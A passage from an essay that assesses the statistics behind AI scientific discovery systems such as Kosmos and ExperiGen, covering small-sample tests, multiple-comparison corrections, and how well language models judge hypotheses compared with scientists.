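| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | The same 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
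| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.66% |

The paper counts the first hypothesis as false, the second as well supported because of CDO1, and the third as uncertain. If OGT and CDO1 count as separate claims, one of the four has strong support.

Calling the first claim false is too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect rank correlation would have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The data don't support the claim, but no result from four cell lines could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Kosmos should have identified the dataset as too small to settle the question.

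The support for CDO1 depends on how Kosmos found the gene. If it chose CDO1 from the literature before looking at the correlations, 0.39% is a small p-value. If it searched the dataset for genes with strong correlations, 0.39% is weak evidence, because 0.39% of 20,000 genes is 78 genes. *When AI Does Science* suggests that Kosmos used both the data and the literature, and the test reused the datasets Kosmos had analyzed. A fair test would measure CDO1 in new cell lines.

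The prostate cancer signature had higher concordance than most random gene sets. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher risk score relapses first, so guessing would give 0.5. But 37% of the random sets had at least as large a hazard ratio, so the paper classed the finding as uncertain. That comparison is weak evidence against the signature. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk rises per unit of the score, so a score that varies little between patients can have a large hazard ratio and still predict poorly. A better reason for doubt is that many gene sets track how fast cells divide, so the signature may repeat a known signal.

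One success in three is compatible with a true success rate from 1% to 91%. The paper also doesn't report how many other hypotheses Kosmos considered, so the three can't be treated as a random sample of its output.

### Scientists and models as judges

Laboratories can't test every hypothesis, so they have to choose which ones to test. The largest study of such choices is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 26 language models propose hypotheses based on the research questions of recent preprints, then asked the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

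Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Three models rated the same hypotheses on the same scale, and no correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. The models' scores clustered slightly above the middle of the scale, which makes them poor at separating good ideas from bad ones. When a scientist had rated one of two hypotheses as more probable, the best of these models picked the same one 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings picked the same one 67% of the time in biology.

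Suppose these percentages were how often a judge ranks a true hypothesis above a false one, and that its scores follow normal distributions. If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, the judge's top 100 would contain about seven true ones at 55% and about 12 at 67%, compared with an average of five in a random draw of 100. Most of the shortlist would be false at either accuracy.

Nobody tested these hypotheses, so agreement with scientists does not establish accuracy. The scientists gave higher probabilities to ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings may learn the same preference. Stronger models than those in the study are now available.

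Bao and colleagues also looked for hypotheses that predict no effect, such as that a gene has no influence on a disease. Every model proposed these less often than the scientists, who seldom proposed them either. This finding is weaker than the claim in their abstract that no model spontaneously proposes them. A system that rarely predicts "no effect" can still test its ideas properly, but it is less likely to look for evidence that an accepted effect is absent.

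In an analysis of 39 million papers, the share of medical and social science abstracts without any negative finding had been falling before ChatGPT's release and rose afterwards. Bao and colleagues attribute this reversal to language models, but other things changed at the same time, which also weakens the inference from the NHANES counts.

### Do discovery systems correct for their own searches?

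Programs that generate hypotheses often correct for only part of their search. Correcting for the number of hypotheses should be easier here than when the hypotheses are scattered across published papers, because a program can count exactly how many it generates.

ExperiGen, a system built by Sengupta and colleagues, divides its significance level by *T*, the maximum number of tests for each starting idea. This accounts for the refinements of one idea but not for the number of starting ideas. If a run explores 100 starting ideas, all false, and each has a 5% chance of producing a discovery, it will report about five false discoveries. The agent that runs the tests should also correct for families of related hypotheses, but it has to decide which hypotheses belong to a family.

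When Sengupta and colleagues compare ExperiGen with other methods, they apply a stricter check, counting a hypothesis as valid only if it remains significant on held-out data after a Bonferroni correction. This is closer to testing a frozen hypothesis on fresh data, but they use it to evaluate the methods, not to decide which hypotheses ExperiGen accepts during its search.

The false discovery rate they report, less than 5%, is the share of accepted hypotheses that reviewers rejected, not the statistical false discovery rate. Reviewers can notice a confounder, but they can't tell by reading that a plausible pattern arose by chance. The live experiment avoided this problem, but it tested only one hypothesis, about the layout of a sign-up form.

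Other systems draw the boundary in different places.

| System | Method of error control | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExperiGen | Bonferroni correction | Refinements of one starting idea | The number of starting ideas |
| POPPER | Product of e-values with a fixed threshold | Repeated tests of one hypothesis | The number of hypotheses |
| DISCO | e-BH with the actual number of hypotheses | All hypotheses in one run | Other runs |
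| Sargsyan's software | LORD error budget | All tests that use the software | Tests run elsewhere |

The co-scientist is harder to place because its Elo ratings do not estimate how many hypotheses are false.

ExperiGen's gap would be simple to close. If the user fixes the number of starting ideas *N* in advance, the program can divide the significance level by *N* × *T* instead of *T*. With 100 starting ideas and five tests of each, the threshold would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001. A study with 80% power to detect an effect at the 0.01 threshold would have about 32% power at 0.0001. Doubling the data would raise that to about 83%, which may be feasible for a collection of 40,000 speeches but not for a study of 200 patients.
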